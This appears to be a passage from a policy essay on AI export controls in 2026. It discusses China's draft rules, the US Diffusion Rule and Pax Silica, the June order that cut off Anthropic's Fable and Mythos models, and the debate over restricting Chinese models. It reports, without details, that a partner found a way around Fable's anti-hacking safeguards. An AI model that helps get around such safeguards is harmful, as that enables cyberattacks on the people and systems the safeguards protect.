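The strictest rules in the table apply to private transfers of weights to a chosen customer, the closest equivalent to sensitive nuclear assistance. But a licence system also lets a government approve such transfers. Beijing has little power to choose who gets Chinese models while companies publish them all. If companies began to keep their best models closed, it could let them supply friendly states and not others.

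The draft leaves companies some room to avoid the controls, since they can publish a model first and then supply it to anyone. According to ChinaTalk, this exemption gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. After that, how much room they have would depend on automatic licences, which the commerce ministry says would let qualifying exporters proceed as soon as they register (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The ministry could also stop issuing licences automatically, which would give it a legal means of blocking a release.

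The ministry says the controls are for safety, in particular to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI to attack critical systems. That explains the proposed ban on malicious code better than it explains the controls on chip design. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on chip design and leading models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The draft would also require a licence for deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators had to use a security review to undo that purchase.

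In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues forecast that Chinese restrictions would begin in late 2028. The commerce ministry published its draft about two months later, and companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it came out. Formal controls thus began about two years earlier than forecast, but the forecast may still prove right about open release, which the draft leaves almost unrestricted.

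Beijing does not appear to have issued a final list by early December. The public could comment until 15 November, and soon afterwards *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, still described the changes as proposed. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, also calls them a proposal, but its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the comment period ended.

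### From the Diffusion Rule to Pax Silica

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world. It would also have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Eighteen close allies and partners would have been exempt from nearly all the limits. The rule exempted published weights, as the Chinese draft does, and both governments chose 10^26 calculations as a threshold. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

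President Trump's officials put more effort into winning customers. Their AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full American AI "stack", from chips to finished applications, to partners (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*). In an executive order that month, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble complete packages for foreign buyers. These packages would include the computing power to run a model, which a free Chinese model does not come with. Buyers would also depend on American companies for spare parts, updates and often the model itself, much as a country with a Russian-operated reactor depends on Russia.

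The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to make its members less reliant on China for chips and AI. Semafor says it has attracted dozens of allies. So far, members can also join China's organisation, WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO the next month. According to Sytnik, Washington has since drafted a warning that countries which join a competing Chinese system may have to leave the American coalition. If Washington carried out that threat, recipients would find it harder to use both suppliers, but the coalition might also lose some members, because WAICO does not require them to give up anything.

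### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time the United States had used export-control powers in this way.

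Fable was the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government issued the order after a trusted partner reported a way around those safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use those models instead.

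Two weeks later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government thus dropped the licence requirement but kept some influence over later releases. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

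Cheung and Wang say that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That may be true of weights that a Chinese company has already published, but the June order shows how quickly the United States can stop foreigners from using a closed American model, even without a general rule on AI exports. The order's weakness was that it applied to friends and rivals alike. A bank in Mumbai or a ministry in London lost access on the same day as any user Washington might have considered dangerous.

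### Should the United States restrict Chinese models?

Kimi K3 came out two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable, and American officials began to argue about how to respond. By late July, according to Cheung and Wang, proposals in Washington included banning open-weight models from particular countries and requiring country-of-origin labels on models.

People who want restrictions often start with distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If Moonshot built K3 partly from the answers of Anthropic's models, as the White House alleges, then an American company paid for research that a competitor is giving away. "Open source is not open season on American IP," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote. A ban would at least deny a company that copies American models its American customers.

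They also worry about how a foreign model might affect its users. Most Chinese developers don't disclose their training data, and the models often follow Beijing's line on sensitive subjects. Semafor mentions testers who found that an assistant built on DeepSeek gave Chinese views on Taiwan's chip industry. An economic agency could absorb such views without noticing. The State Department also warns that countries which accept Chinese models will come to depend on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards.

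Opponents can answer that users who hold the weights can correct such a slant. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, notes that Chinese models used abroad sometimes answer questions they would have to refuse inside China. An article in *Noema* magazine argues that Western models also have built-in attitudes, and that customers can't change them in a closed model. Defenders may need open weights too, as Hugging Face did in July when American models refused to analyse an attack.

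A ban would also not affect most of the people it was meant to. American companies would have to give up a cheap product, while foreign competitors could keep using it and criminals would still have their saved copies. Munga suggests competing instead, because African developers choose Chinese models as products and would consider an equally good American one.

The distillation argument supports penalties for companies that copied, but it is a poor reason to ban models from every Chinese developer. The worry about slanted or unsafe answers is strongest for governments, which can set rules for their own offices without forbidding everyone else to use the models. Labelling interferes less than a ban, but it is difficult because developers have made more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If an American company has retrained a Chinese model, customers would learn little about it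 from a label that reads only "Chinese" or "American".

### How recipients hedge

Governments and developers outside China and the United States have mostly avoided picking a side. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, and the Tanzanian government signed the WAICO agreement in July, according to Fudan University (2026). Yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, head of the country's information technology commission, told Semafor that America was ahead in AI and China was only catching up. He is preparing a national system on which start-ups can use models from either country. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

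Developers often care more about cost and convenience than about where a model comes from. Sunflower, a Ugandan model that works in several languages, uses Alibaba's Qwen 3, but its developer now uses Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga says the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn to handle speech, which is useful where many people cannot read.

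In Southeast Asia, Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but its national AI programme has built a model on Qwen, and the government was considering an invitation to join WAICO. Indonesia and Laos were among WAICO's first members, and Vietnam and Brunei signed two weeks later. The prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia also attended the Shanghai conference, according to KrASIA. Signing commits these governments to little. Many have yet to ratify the agreement, and it doesn't stop them from buying American AI.

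India had more to lose from the American order of June 2026. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had included India in Project Glasswing, its early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, had just announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that Indian officials planned to ask Washington to restore access while seeking a much larger budget for Indian models.

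Some Indian business leaders wanted to go further. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, urged the government to ensure that Indian organisations used smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Although China is India's rival and helped Pakistan build its bomb, Vembu could recommend Chinese models because China cannot cut off a downloaded copy.

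European governments reacted much as India's did. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the European Union asked Washington for exemptions. Fortune (2026) describes new calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers that a country controls itself. These are mostly attempts to depend less on any other country, and China is at best a temporary alternative.

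A small calculation shows why a cut-off might lead a customer to add a second supplier without leaving the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed American model is worth $100 a month to a company after costs and a downloaded Chinese one is worth $70. A cut-off lasts two months, and a company with no backup needs all that time to install one. Keeping the Chinese model ready costs $2 a month and saves $140 whenever a cut-off happens, so the backup pays for itself if cut-offs come more often than once every 70 months. A company that has this backup, however, should keep using the American model whenever it can. If f is the share of the time that the American model is unavailable, the two together are worth

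98 − 30f

dollars a month on average, against $70 for the Chinese model alone. The company would abandon the American model only if it were unavailable more than 93 per cent of the time.

But if a lower price makes the Chinese model worth $105 a month after costs, the company should switch even if it would never lose access to its current model. A long ban would have a larger effect than a short one, because companies would build their products around the substitute and might not go back.

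Fortune (2026) suggested that the cut-off could greatly help open models, including Chinese ones, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Z.ai. Chinese models gained users afterwards. But the cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and K3 came out soon after it ended, so the increase may be due more to better and cheaper models than to fear of Washington. No government is known to have given up American AI because of the cut-off.

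China could lose customers in the same way. If the commerce ministry refused to let Alibaba publish its next large model, developers who build on Qwen would keep the versions they have but might choose Gemma for their next project. This gives Beijing a reason to keep the licences automatic while it is trying to win users.

### Has any government supplied AI to a rival's rival?

No government is publicly known to have privately given a leading model's weights to a rival's rival. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for nuclear transfers, because copying weights leaves no building site for a satellite to photograph. Even when there was a building site to find, the United States didn't notice Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona for three years.

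Governments have supplied narrower military AI. In July 2025 the American company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The kits use AI to help a drone follow its target even when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Ukraine is at war with Russia, a US rival, so the United States is arming a rival's rival with AI. But this resembles the supply of Stinger missiles more than sensitive nuclear assistance, because the kits are finished weapon parts and don't give Ukraine the ability to build advanced AI. The supplier is also the leading power in AI, not a weaker state trying to constrain the leader.

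China's choice of recipients does not fit the nuclear pattern. When it gave Pakistan a bomb design, it chose one country with which it shared an enemy. Its published AI models are also open to India, Taiwan and the United States. WAICO is a better test, since Beijing could have limited membership to states hostile to Washington. Iran joined, and its delegates asked at the first meeting for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. But Beijing also admitted Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan and invited Singapore. It seems to want as many members as possible, which is more consistent with seeking influence over standards than with arming its rival's enemies.

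The timing of Beijing's proposed export controls is harder to interpret. Beijing proposed them between Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 and Trump's visit to China in November, and a supplier that had been spreading AI to hurt the United States might well cut back when relations improved. But the commerce ministry had begun its talks with developers by early July, before the row over K3, and its draft does not restrict the open releases that trouble American companies most.

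The United States acts more as Kroenig expects a superpower to. It tries to keep its most dangerous models away from rivals and prefers to supply trusted partners. But it has treated those partners differently than it did in the nuclear case. American officials in the 1970s offered South Korea and France something in return for giving up a reprocessing plant, while Britain and India lost access to Fable in June 2026 without warning or compensation. That gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

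China, too, may be starting to act more like a leading power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's own models lagged, and became more concerned as they approached the frontier. Kroenig suspected a similar shift behind the decline in China's nuclear exports as its armed forces modernised. But the new controls could equally come from a wish to protect valuable technology from competitors, and ChinaTalk's reading of the draft supports that explanation for the largest models.

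The two governments have not formed anything like the nuclear suppliers' cartel. When China published its draft in October, they were making progress on a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Both have moved to restrict AI that is good at hacking. A cartel would need common rules on what nobody may release, but Beijing is still urging other countries to publish.
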